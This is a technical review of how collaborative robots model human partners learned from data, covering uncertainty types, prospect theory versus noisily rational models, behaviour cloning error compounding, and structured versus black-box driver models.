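# Robust and risk-sensitive robot policies for working with people whose behaviour is learned from data

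## What makes working with a person a decision problem under uncertainty?

In human-robot collaboration, a person and a robot pursue a shared goal and each depends on what the other does. Researchers study it for factories, hospitals, workshops and homes, and many of their experiments involve handing objects over, carrying something together or assembling a product side by side. In all of these tasks, the robot has to act before it knows what the person will do.

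In *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied handovers using recordings of a wheeled robot that brought materials to 20 people, each of whom spent about an hour building and painting a wooden birdhouse. A hidden operator steered the robot and repeatedly had to decide when to set off towards the person, when to stretch out the arm, whether to offer the object on the left, in the middle or on the right, and when to withdraw. According to *Crafting with a Robot Assistant* (2023), the operator sometimes sent the robot on its nine-second drive from the storage desk before the person had signalled, guessing that the person would finish the current task before it arrived. If such a guess is wrong, either the robot or the person has to wait.

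When two partners carry something together, they also push against each other. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) studies a person and a robot moving a table out of a room. They can turn the table either way round, but the robot should face the door because otherwise its sensors cannot detect the exit accurately. A person who doesn't know this may start turning the table the other way, and the robot must then insist or give in. Insisting works if the person follows, but in pilot studies several people wanted their own way and lost trust in a robot that did not adapt.

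In shared assembly, the person usually does the complicated work with tools and the robot does simpler jobs, so the robot has to judge how far the person has got and what they will need next. In *How to be Helpful?*, for example, participants built a miniature table with a robot called Baxter, using 16 screws and a single screwdriver.

### The robot's problem as a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some *state*, which describes everything relevant to the decision, such as where the table is and which way each partner is turning it. The robot picks an *action*, and a *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Each step also yields a *reward*, a number that measures how good or bad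 the step was for the task.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the robot's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. The *return* is the total reward over one run of the task. Many authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so a table delivered sooner counts for more. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the ways a run could go.

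*Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. A person and a robot move around a grid of twelve cells with two broken devices, which they can repair only by working on them at the same time, and a third device that the robot can service alone. The team earns 100 points once all the devices work, and loses 2 for nearly every action and 20 for an invalid one. The problem has 2,304 states even though the grid is small.

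### The person inside the transition function

The robot chooses only its own action, but the next state depends on the person's action too. The human "is not another actuator that the robot can control", wrote Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*. What the robot can do is predict. Suppose the designer knows the joint effect of both actions: if the robot does this and the person does that, the table ends up there. Call that function T. Call the human model π_H; it gives the probability of each human action a_H in state s. The transitions that the robot faces when it takes action a_R are then

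P(s′ | s, a_R) = Σ π_H(a_H | s) × T(s′ | s, a_R, a_H), summed over all human actions a_H.

To get the probability of reaching the next state s′, we multiply the probability of each thing the person might do by the probability that it leads to s′, then add up the results.

The formula treats the person as part of the robot's environment, like friction, so any method for solving Markov decision processes applies. It also means that an error in the human model is an error in the robot's model of its environment. A designer can measure the mechanics of a table, but π_H has to be learned from data, and if it is wrong, the robot will plan competently for the wrong environment. The error in the predicted next state is never larger than the error in the predicted human action. Confusing actions that lead to the same result adds no error to the next-state prediction, but if each action leads to a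 different state, the two errors are equal.

The table task shows how much this can matter. Nikolaidis and Kwon's team give each person a number α, the *adaptability*, which is the probability that the person switches to the robot's plan at the next step whenever the two disagree. In an example with invented rewards, turning the table the robot's way earns 10, turning it the person's way earns 6, and each step of disagreement subtracts 1. A robot that gives in at once gets 6. A robot that insists until the person switches waits 1/α steps on average, so its expected return is 10 − 1/α. This is 8 when α is 0.5, so the robot should insist, but 0 when α is 0.1, so it should give in. A robot whose model puts α at 0.5 when the true value is 0.1 will insist, and its expected return will be 0 instead of 6. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022)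 makes the general point that even small errors in the model can cause significant errors in the solution in all planning of this kind.

The formula also simplifies by making the person's behaviour depend only on the current state, whereas real people remember what the robot did and respond to it. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) therefore lets the human policy depend on the robot's current action and the entire history of the interaction. Nikolaidis and Kwon's team used a simpler remedy, which is to include the last few moves of both partners in the state.

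Neither remedy removes what You and colleagues call a chicken-and-egg problem. The robot needs a model of the person to plan, but the person's behaviour depends on the robot's, which the designer is still working out. Collecting data does not solve this, because people will only collaborate with a robot that already collaborates. You and colleagues get around the problem by pretending that the person also controls the robot, working out good joint plans, and then extracting the person's part.

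### Chance, ignorance and strangers

Writers on uncertainty commonly distinguish two kinds, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate with a coin and a Swahili word in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is the variability that remains however much data one collects. Nobody can say whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and studying the coin further will not help. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more information reduces it. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up in a dictionary.

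A robot's uncertainty about people has three sources, and they do not fall neatly into these two boxes.

One source of uncertainty is that the same person varies from moment to moment. Huber, Kupferberg and colleagues (2013), in *Spatiotemporal Movement Planning and Rapid Adaptation for Manual Interaction*, had one person pass six wooden cubes to another and timed how long the receiver took to start reaching after the giver lifted each cube. The average was 0.23 seconds when the giver chose a natural position and 0.53 seconds when the giver was told to offer the cube 20 centimetres to the side. Reactions became faster over the six trials only when the position stayed the same. So some of the apparent noise in a person's timing is caused by factors such as the partner's movements and what the person has just learned. Including those factors in a model reduces the variation left to chance.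 Some variation will remain in any model that a robot could use in practice, and that remainder is aleatoric.

People also differ from one another. In the birdhouse sessions, participants used personal "start" gestures to tell the operator they were ready for the next object. In an online version of the table task, 60 percent of participants adopted the robot's plan when the robot communicated only by turning the table. These differences follow some patterns. In pilot studies, Nikolaidis and colleagues found that people kept to a limited number of "dominant" strategies even where many sequences of actions would have finished the job. The researchers could also sort participants in a hand-finishing task into a few types.

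The last source of uncertainty is that the robot, or its designer, has seen few people. The birdhouse recordings contain 565 handovers, but they come from only 20 people, with an average age of 27. If one person in ten has some habit that matters for handovers, a random sample of 20 people will miss it about 12 percent of the time, and recording the same 20 for another hour will not reveal it. This uncertainty is epistemic. Tian and colleagues trained a classifier on the recordings to reproduce the operator's choice of position (left, middle or right) from the person's posture. It was correct on 78.6 percent of new handovers with people it had trained on, and on 74.1 percent of handovers with people it had not. Always guessing "middle" would have matched about 65 percent of the recorded data. For the timing decisions, both scores were 98 to 99 percent. The drop for position is modest, and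 it is indirect evidence, since the classifier copied an operator and did not predict the participants. But one would expect the drop to appear there, because the researchers observed that the operator's choice of position depended on individual preferences and the progress of the task, while the timing depended mainly on what the person had just done.

Differences between people are the awkward case, because they look like chance until the robot meets someone, when they become a matter of which kind of person it has met. In the table example, suppose that half the population has an adaptability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The chance that a stranger switches after the first disagreement is then one half. To a robot that has met nobody, this is indistinguishable from a coin toss, and more recordings of other people would only confirm the figure. The designer might therefore set adaptability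 to 0.5 in the model, and the robot would expect a return of 8 from insisting. In fact it would average about 8.9 with the adaptable half and zero with the stubborn half, or 4.4 overall, which is worse than always giving in.

The averaged model predicts the first step correctly but gets every later step wrong. After one refusal, the probability that the person is adaptable falls from 50 percent to 10, and the chance that they switch at the next step is 18 percent, while the averaged model still puts it at 50. A robot that keeps track of this will insist once and then give in, and will average 7, better than either fixed rule. Nikolaidis and Kwon's team built their planner this way. It treats each person's adaptability as fixed throughout the task and each switch as a matter of chance. The robot holds a *belief*, a probability for each possible level of adaptability, which it updates as it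 watches the person.

Costen, Rigter and colleagues, in *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, compared the two approaches in the computer game Angry Birds. Before each shot, their system decided whether a simulated human player of unknown skill or an automatic player should take it. One version used a single model that averaged skilled and unskilled players, while the other held a belief about the current player's skill. The two versions did about equally well when nearly all the players were skilled or nearly all were unskilled, but the version with the belief hit more targets when the population was mixed. However, the simulated humans were two programs whose skill stayed fixed during a game, which makes them easier to learn about than real people.

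Whether an uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic thus depends partly on what the robot can observe and do. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* makes the same point about chatbots, where uncertainty that looks irreducible given a single question becomes reducible if the system can ask a follow-up. A robot can also ask questions, or it can pull gently on the table and observe the response.

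### Rigter's proposal

Rigter's doctoral thesis at Oxford develops algorithms for making decisions when both chance and ignorance matter. A human appears in only one chapter, as a demonstrator who never makes a mistake and whose effort carries a fixed penalty. The proposal about collaboration comes in the closing pages, among directions for future work.

Working with a person is a decision problem under uncertainty because, as Rigter writes, human behaviour is "both unpredictable, and variable between humans". This also makes it hard to model by hand, so Rigter recommends deriving the human model from data. Because that model is itself uncertain, Rigter also recommends training the robot with either a robust objective, which judges a policy by the worst model the designers consider possible, or a risk-sensitive one, which gives bad outcomes extra weight. This approach follows two earlier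 chapters, in which Rigter learned a model of an environment from a fixed set of recordings and trained a policy inside it while guarding against the places where the model was likely to be wrong. The same method can in principle cover people if the person is treated as part of the transition function. Rigter adds that policies which adapt during use would help a robot that works with many different people.

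The thesis contains no experiment on any of this and claims only that the approach "may be an effective means" of coping with human unpredictability. It cites a single work for the claim that hand-crafted models fall short, the Angry Birds paper, which used simulated humans. The reasons are also weaker than they first look. A hand-written model can account for variation between people by including an unknown number, such as α, that the robot estimates as it works, and data will not remove whatever is truly random in a person's behaviour. Recordings can capture behaviour that no designer thought to write down, but the model then depends on the few people who were recorded. The cautious objective is meant to compensate for that dependence, but the thesis does not establish whether it does so with real people or merely makes the robot too timid to be much help.

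## Why is human behaviour hard to specify by hand?

Rigter argues that the human model should be learned from data because it is hard to write by hand, though many researchers have tried. A hand-written human model is a formula that a designer chooses in advance, usually with a few numbers fitted to recorded behaviour. Most such formulas in robotics assume that a person pursues some reward, and they differ in how competently the person pursues it.

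The simplest assumption is that people are perfectly rational and always take the action with the highest expected reward. A designer who knows the reward can use this model without recordings of people. But the model gives every other action a probability of zero, so it rules out even a single mistake.

The *noisily rational* model, also called the Boltzmann model, allows for slips by making better actions exponentially more likely:

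P(a) = exp(θ × R(a)) / Σ exp(θ × R(a′)), summed over all the actions a′ open to the person.

Here R(a) is the expected reward of action a, and θ sets how reliably the person picks the best action. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) calls θ the rationality coefficient. When θ is zero, every action is equally likely, and as θ grows, the probability of the best action approaches one. Some authors, including You and colleagues, divide the reward by a temperature T instead of multiplying it by θ. This is the same formula with T = 1/θ, so a high temperature describes an erratic person.

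Under this formula, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, which is plausible, and the designer has only one number to fit. *A Survey of Mental Modeling Techniques in Human–Robot Teaming* (Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes, 2020) describes it as a popular method in robotics. A widely used form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward from recorded behaviour, uses the same exponential assumption.

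### A hundred dollars for certain

Suppose someone can choose between 100 dollars and a gamble that pays 130 dollars with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The gamble's mean payoff is 0.8 × 130 = 104 dollars, so a perfectly rational person takes it. Kwon and colleagues note that people tend to take the sure 100 dollars instead. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, called this the certainty effect, meaning that people give too much weight to outcomes they consider certain compared with merely probable ones.

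The noisily rational model cannot reproduce this preference. It gives the gamble a probability of 88 percent if θ is 0.5 and 60 percent if θ is 0.1. If θ is zero, the gamble and the sure sum are equally likely. Stanford AI Lab notes in its summary of the work that no value of θ makes a suboptimal action the most likely one. The noise in the formula represents random slips, not a preference that most people share.

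*Cumulative prospect theory*, which Tversky and Kahneman (1992) introduced, is a model from behavioural economics that changes both the rewards and the probabilities before combining them. A *value function* turns a gain R into R^α and a loss of size L into −λ × L^β. Exponents below one flatten the curve, so the step from 100 to 130 dollars feels smaller than the step from 0 to 30, and a λ above one makes losses loom larger than gains. A *weighting function* then replaces the probability p of a gain with

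w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

which inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. Losses have the same function with an exponent δ in place of γ. The theory is "cumulative" because, where there are several possible gains, the function applies to running totals. The weight of the second-best outcome, for instance, is w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁). Kwon and colleagues put the resulting values into the exponential formula above in place of the expected rewards, so their model has six adjustable numbers where the noisily rational model has one.

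*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives Tversky and Kahneman's own estimates as 0.88 for α and β, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ.

| Model | Value of the sure 100 | Value of the gamble | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 100 | 104 | Always the gamble |
| Noisily rational, θ = 0.1 | 100 | 104 | The gamble, 60 percent of the time |
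| Prospect theory, value function only | 57.5 | 58.0 | The gamble, by a hair |
| Prospect theory in full | 57.5 | 44.0 | Usually the sure sum |

The probability weighting does most of the work. It shrinks the 80 percent chance of winning to 61 percent, and that reverses the choice.

### Driving and cup stacking

Kwon and colleagues tested the two models first in an online survey about driving choices. Thirty workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would pay a fee for returning the car late. The researchers set the chance of a red light at 5 or 95 percent. They also varied how much people knew about that chance and whether they had eight seconds or unlimited time to decide.

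Most people chose to stop in every version. When the chance of a ticket was 95 percent, stopping was the better choice, and both models fitted the data equally well. When the chance was 5 percent, the ticket cost only 25 dollars on average and accelerating was better. Most people still stopped, and only prospect theory could account for this. When one option was far better than the other, people picked it in 93 percent of trials, so the bias seems to matter mainly when the options are close in value.

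In the other main task, a person and a robot arm stacked five cups into one of two towers. The stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. The unstable tower took less effort and earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80 percent of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Fifty people watched videos of both towers and said which they would build, and ten members of the Stanford community then built towers with the real robot. According to Stanford AI Lab, 84 percent preferred the stable tower in preliminary studies, and participants in the laboratory built it in 75 percent of trials.

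Each participant in the laboratory practised ten times and then built one tower with each version of the robot. The version with the noisily rational model predicted that the person would build the unstable tower, so it often reached for the cup that the person wanted and had to plan again. With the prospect-theory version, the teams finished sooner and the robot's arm travelled less far. Participants also rated that version as more efficient, but their ratings of enjoyment and of how well the robot understood them did not differ reliably between versions. A person who plays safe in this game gives up only one point on average, but a robot that doesn't predict this choice reaches for the wrong cup most of the time.

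The prediction scores are weaker evidence for prospect theory than they look. In the cup survey, the researchers fitted both models to people's choices and then scored them on the same choices. The models had to predict only one number, the share of people who chose the stable tower. Prospect theory has six adjustable parameters and can match any share, while the noisily rational model can't put that share above 50 percent. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, prospect theory would have wrongly favoured the unstable tower, because the weighting function raises the 20 percent chance of success to 26 percent, which makes the unstable tower worth 15.7 and the stable one 14.0. The theory fits the cup data only because the researchers re-estimated its parameters. A robot that counted which tower earlier participants had built would also have reached for the right cup.

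A smaller experiment is more convincing because it tested the models on new choices. Seventeen people played two maze games without knowing which of two sets of rewards applied; one set had a probability of 95 percent and the other 5. Kwon and colleagues fitted the models to each person's route through one maze and used them to predict the route through the other, and prospect theory predicted better. Twelve of the 17 chose a 5 percent chance of 25 points over a certain 2. Fifteen avoided a road that offered 1.6 points with a 5 percent chance of losing 10, and took about 0.9 instead, although the risky road was worth more on average. At least ten people therefore sought risk in one choice and avoided it in the other.

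Probability weighting can explain both, because it inflates a 5 percent chance to 13 percent for a gain and 11 percent for a loss. The curvature of the value function alone cannot explain all the choices here. An exponent below 0.85 would make the sure 100 dollars more attractive than the gamble, but a person who prefers a 5 percent chance of 25 points to a certain 2 points would need an exponent of at least about 1.19.

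### Inferring what a risk-averse person wants

A wrong human model also does damage when a robot learns its goal from people's choices. In preference learning, a person compares pairs of robot behaviours and an algorithm fits a reward function to the answers. Tung and colleagues studied this in a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. They ran each possible robot action 50 times and recorded features such as collisions, progress towards the goal and distance from people. Simulated users then chose between actions, some by expected value and some by prospect theory. One learning algorithm assumed that users chose by expected value, while the other estimated the reward and the parameters of prospect theory together.

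With users who followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory learner did much better, and the expected-value learner kept making worse choices even as the number of comparisons grew. Suppose a user treats a 5 percent chance of collision as if it were 11 percent. A learner that assumes expected value can explain the user's caution only by concluding that collisions matter about twice as much to that user as they really do. It will then apply this exaggerated penalty even when a collision is likely and the user does not inflate the risk. With users who followed expected value, the expected-value learner did better, because the prospect-theory learner's extra parameters only slowed learning. No human took part, so the experiment shows what happens if people follow prospect theory but doesn't test whether they do.

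Other researchers infer attitudes to risk from what people do. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, by Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, begins with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People appear to dislike unknown odds as well as bad ones, because they prefer to draw from the known urn whether red or black wins, and no single belief about the unknown urn can justify both choices.

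Majumdar and colleagues therefore assume that a person judges each action by its worst expected cost over a set of probability distributions. A person whose set contains only the true distribution is neutral towards risk, and one whose set contains every distribution prepares for the worst outcome. To estimate a person's set, the algorithm starts with every distribution and uses each recorded action to rule some out.

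Ten people used a joystick to follow a simulated car that changed its movement at random every two seconds. Some hung back just before each change, while others stayed close. With one minute of training data per person, the risk-sensitive method predicted the following distance better than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten, by as much as 30 percent. For one participant, its error was about twice that of the risk-neutral model (11.6 against 5.6). Perhaps because one minute of data was too little, the algorithm had ruled out almost nothing and so treated this person as extremely pessimistic. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) repeated the game with ten people in a realistic driving simulator and reports an improvement of about 22 percent for one highly risk-averse driver.

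### A cautious person and a cautious robot

All of this work concerns the *person's* attitude to risk, whereas Rigter's proposal concerns the *robot's* caution about what the person might do. Papers in both areas use the phrase "risk-sensitive", but the two ideas can require opposite actions.

Suppose a self-driving car needs to turn left across the path of an oncoming driver who faces a yellow light. If the car's model includes the driver's aversion to risk, it predicts that the driver will probably stop, so a car that maximises its expected return may turn. A cautious car with the same model may wait, because there is still a small chance that the driver will run the light and the cars will crash. Kwon and colleagues stress that their method differs from making a robot always act cautiously. Their robot arm reached for the stable tower's cup because the model predicted that the person would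 build that tower. A designer can also combine the two by giving the robot a realistic model of a risk-averse person and a cautious objective.

### The person is also predicting the robot

In the driving games, the leading car moved at random and did not respond to the participant. Real collaborators respond to each other, so the chicken-and-egg problem described by You and colleagues arises again. Which cup a person picks up depends on what they expect the robot to do, but the designer has not finished designing the robot.

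How people behave depends on how the robot behaves, and this affects hand-written models as much as learned ones. A designer who writes a model by hand has to imagine the robot's behaviour first, while recordings show only how people act with the robot used at the time. In the birdhouse sessions, a hidden operator made the robot a competent partner, and participants may behave differently with a machine that is slower to understand them.

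Designers deal with this circularity by making an assumption about how much the person thinks about the robot. The simplest assumption, which You and colleagues call a first-order model, is that the person ignores the robot. This removes the circularity and may be adequate for predicting a pedestrian who hasn't noticed the robot. It fails in You and colleagues' joint repair task, because a person who ignored the robot would have no reason to go to a broken device and wait there for help.

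In a second-order model, the robot reasons about the person's model of the robot. Tabrez et al. describe work in which the person infers the robot's goals by watching it, so the robot can choose movements that make those goals clearer. It is hard to decide how many levels of this reasoning to include, since the person may also wonder what the robot believes about them, and so on without end. You et al. use a second-order model with human policies that a planner generates automatically.

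The designer can also assume a shared mental model, in which the person and the robot have the same expectations and each carries out their half of a joint plan. The designer then works out both halves together, so neither has to be specified first. But the person must know their half and stick to it, and You et al. object that it may be too complex to explain or learn. Tabrez et al. describe one remedy, cross-training, in which the person and the robot swap roles until they arrive at a common plan.

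### What the case against hand-written models amounts to

Rigter cites only one paper against hand-crafted models, in which Costen and colleagues criticise simple human models in earlier systems that share control between a person and a machine. One system assumed that the human driver was perfect, another that human performance never changed, and a third that everyone tires after the same number of steps.

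Costen and colleagues also simulated a drone that had to take a good photograph at each of four places. An alert human operator succeeded 90 percent of the time, a tired one 30 percent and the autopilot 60 percent. Their system could not observe tiredness directly, so it estimated the probability that the operator was alert and updated the estimate after each photograph. If the estimate is 80 percent, a single failed photograph lowers it to 36 percent, and the autopilot becomes the better choice. A system that assumed the operator would tire at a fixed time used more fuel, and much more when the simulated operator tired sooner than its model predicted.

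The better model was also hand-written. The designers modelled the operator as either alert or tired and based the success rates on an earlier paper. In Angry Birds, they estimated the success rates from 150 recorded games for each simulated player but chose the two skill levels themselves. Neither test included a model whose form came from data. The paper therefore shows that a richer hand-written model that updates its beliefs can beat a crude one, but it does not directly support replacing hand-written models with learned ones.

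Hand-written structure also has advantages. It can work with little data. One minute of driving was enough to improve predictions for most of Majumdar and colleagues' participants, whereas Kwon and colleagues say that learning-based human models usually need a lot of data. This trade-off is relevant to Swamy and colleagues' comparison of structured and black-box models. A designer can also inspect a formula to see why it predicts badly. In the realistic driving simulator, the risk-neutral model did clearly better than the researchers' own model at four moments during the risk-averse driver's test, and the researchers could trace all four to the extra weight their model gave to the leading car slowing down.

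If a hand-written formula has the wrong form, more data will not fix it. The noisily rational model will never predict that most people take the sure 100 dollars, however many people the designer records. A more flexible formula can predict this, but Kwon and colleagues warn that the extra parameters may overfit when data are scarce. Someone also has to think of an addition to the formula for each further human failing, such as forgetting, planning only a few steps ahead or believing something false.

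Reward-based formulas also require the robot to know which rewards and probabilities the person faces. The rules of the cup task specified both, but nobody can specify them that way for a person who is painting a birdhouse and has their own idea of how it should look.

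## What does a human model learned from data get right and wrong?

A model learned from recordings captures people's habits only in the situations recorded, and a robot that acts on the model will usually create new situations. Researchers call a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those met in use *distribution shift*, and it causes most of the problems with learned human models.

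### Three ways to use recordings

*Behaviour cloning* fits a model directly to recorded human actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it as ordinary supervised learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a model until it maps recorded situations to the actions the person took, without trying to work out what the person wanted. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, cloned players of a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in pots and deliver soup. For each kitchen layout, they had 12 to 17 usable recordings of pairs of people, each about 1,200 time steps long, which they split between two models. This is little data for a neural network, so they gave each model 64 hand-chosen features, such as the position of the nearest onion, instead of the full state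 of the game. A cloned model may therefore still contain a good deal of the designer's judgement.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain the recorded actions. The designer lists features the person might care about, such as speed or distance from other cars, and the algorithm finds a weight for each. To predict what the person will do in a new situation, the robot works out which actions would earn the most reward. The method also needs an assumption about how people turn rewards into actions, such as the noisily rational formula. Skalse and Abate point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that real people are much more complex than any of the usual assumptions imply. They conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that a very slightly wrong assumption can lead to a very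 wrong reward. A wrong reward may still give good predictions for a while, because two rewards can favour the same action in every recorded situation and favour different actions only in new ones.

The third method uses no human model. An operator steers a robot by remote control while it works with a person, and an algorithm then trains a policy to predict the *robot's* actions from its camera recordings. The recordings must include the robot's movements, and the operator must steer well because the policy will also copy mistakes. *Learning to Assist* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

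In *Human-Centered Collaborative Robots with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ghadirzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2020) recorded 200 sessions in which two people packed boxes together without a robot. They then replayed one person's movements in a simulator while a robot policy learned by trial and error when to fetch which item. Because the movements were replayed, the simulated person could not react to the robot.

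A policy trained in either of these ways does not separately predict what the person will do. Rigter's proposal needs a model of the person, so that the designer can vary it to prepare the robot for the worst plausible human behaviour.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a cloned model predicts the wrong action in 1 percent of steps in situations like those in the recordings. Its error rate over a whole simulation can be higher, because a wrong action can take the simulated person into a situation that the recordings don't cover. In the worst case, every later prediction is also wrong.

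Call the error rate ε and the number of steps T. A first mistake at step 1 spoils T predictions, a first mistake at step 2 spoils T − 1, and so on. Each of these has a probability of at most ε, so the expected number of errors is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ ε × T² / 2.

A human model's total error can be of order εT², where ε is the error rate per step and T is the number of steps. With an error rate of 1 percent, the exact worst case is about half an error in 10 steps and about 37 errors in 100 steps. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) credits the result to Ross and Bagnell (2010), who also showed that no better guarantee is possible for behaviour cloning in general. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this quadratic growth to the learner's inability to get back on track after a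 mistake. The error can grow much more slowly in tasks that allow recovery. For example, if a simulated person picks up the wrong cube, the model can recover if the recordings show people putting wrong cubes back.

The number of steps over which a human model's errors can build up depends on how the robot uses the model. If the robot plans five steps ahead, then observes the person and plans again, each plan starts from the real situation and errors can grow for only five steps. A robot that trains in simulation with a cloned partner needs that partner to behave sensibly for the entire run, which was 400 steps in Carroll and colleagues' tests. Their cloned cooks sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a cook move at random after three steps in the same place.

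Cloned drivers can crash far more often than hand-written driving formulas. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, trained three neural networks on recordings of German motorway traffic and let them drive in a simulator. The networks crashed in 45, 49 and 63 percent of runs. Three hand-written formulas, whose parameters were fitted to the same kind of recordings, crashed in 0.06 percent of runs or fewer. The network that crashed most also best matched the human data overall on speeds, accelerations and distances. Motorway recordings contain few near-crashes, so a cloned driver has few examples of how to recover when it drifts towards another car.

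Directly cloning the robot's actions can also cause timing errors. Vision-language-action models often output a short sequence of movements at once. Xu and colleagues found that such a sequence can continue past the point when the robot should have waited for the person, so that it offers a tool too early. The problem got worse when the robot carried out more of each sequence before looking again. In a study with 16 people on a long assembly task, a correction called steering let the robot use longer sequences. Teams worked faster and failed less often with it than with a policy that used shorter sequences.

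### The robot finds the model's mistakes

The Overcooked recordings show people playing with other people, but the robot's policy has to account for how people play with the robot. In Carroll and colleagues' study, some of the artificial cooks always carried soup along the same path, even when someone stood in the way, and the human players learned to keep clear. The cloned cook did not learn during a game, so an agent that trained with it could not learn that people adapt.

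A more serious problem arises when an algorithm searches for the policy that does best against the model. Suppose that ten plans are equally good and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. The robot picks the plan with the highest estimate, and that estimate is on average 1.5 points too high. With a hundred plans, it is 2.5 points too high. This happens even if the model is right on average, because the search favours plans that the model overrates. *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models* (2026) warns that a planner will exploit a model's errors wherever the model's output does not indicate that it may be wrong.

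In Overcooked, agents that trained from the start with a competent cloned cook often learned to let it do all the work. The researchers avoided this by training the agents with copies of themselves first and introducing the cloned cook gradually. They also tried a planner that searched for the best actions given the cloned cook's predicted moves. It did well when it had the exact model of its partner. When its partner was instead the second cloned cook, trained on the other half of the recordings, the pair often got stuck in a loop and delivered little or no soup. They stayed stuck because both partners always chose their most likely action in these tests.

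The usual remedy is to record people working with the current robot, refit the model, retrain the robot and repeat. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) applies the same idea to robot skills, with an expert correcting the learned policy in the situations it reaches, but notes that this still isn't guaranteed to cover every unfamiliar situation. In collaboration, the first participants also have to work with a robot that performs poorly.

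New recordings can correct the human model when it overrates a plan, because the robot tries the plan and the recordings show what went wrong. But if the model underrates a plan, the robot never tries it, so the error goes uncorrected.

### A merge that the robot never tries

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) encountered this second kind of error in a driving simulation, and they described it further in a 2020 revision. A robot car starts in the middle lane of a three-lane road, ahead of a human-driven car in the middle or left lane. Two trucks farther ahead block the middle and right lanes, so the robot has to move left. It does best by merging in front of the person, who will make room, and loses time if it waits for the person to pass.

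The researchers compared three approaches. The first was a structured model, which they call a theory of mind. It assumes that the driver maximises a weighted sum of known features, including progress and distance from other cars, and learns the weights by inverse reinforcement learning. The second was a black-box neural network that predicts the driver's actions from recent movements and the robot's plan. The third was a model-free algorithm that learned the robot's policy by trial and error, without a model of the driver.

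The black-box network had three versions, each trained on different data. The off-policy version learned from recordings in which the robot drove past at constant speed. The on-policy version learned from new recordings collected throughout training with the robot's current policy. The idealised version also learned from recordings of a robot that already drove optimally, which a designer would not normally have.

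All the human models were first trained on recordings of the person driving alone. With the structured model, the robot merged in front of the person even before it had any data on the two cars together, because the assumption that drivers avoid collisions was built into the model. The recordings of the robot at constant speed then improved its performance further. The black-box network's predictions were similar at first, but it had been trained only on a driver with nobody to react to, so it predicted that the robot's plan would make almost no difference to the person, and the robot planned to wait.

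More off-policy data did not help the network, since those recordings showed only mild reactions. On-policy data did not help either, because the robot never tried to merge in front and so never recorded a person making room. Only the idealised version matched the structured model, and it needed about ten times as much data. The model-free algorithm used several orders of magnitude more data than the others and still did much worse.

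This first comparison favoured the structured model, because the simulated driver made decisions exactly as that model assumed. The driver also had access to the robot's plan for the next few steps. The researchers therefore created eight altered drivers that broke the model's assumptions.

| Altered driver | What changed |
|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Cannot see cars in its blind spots |
| Lane prediction | Swerves out of its lane if the robot turns slightly towards it |
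| Myopic | Plans only one step ahead |
| Non-isotropic distance | Minds a car in its own lane more than one alongside |
| Bounded controls | Can accelerate and turn only half as sharply |
| Blind-spot protective | Dislikes having another car in its blind spot |
| Panicking | Has the same reduced controls and stops if a car is close behind |
| Aggressive | Tries to stay in front of the robot |

The structured model did better at first with all the drivers. With enough data, the black-box network usually caught up but did not overtake it. The structured model also tended to do better when the researchers trained both models on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones. The myopic, panicking and bounded drivers were slower, which made it even easier to merge in front of them. The black-box network predicted these unfamiliar drivers poorly.

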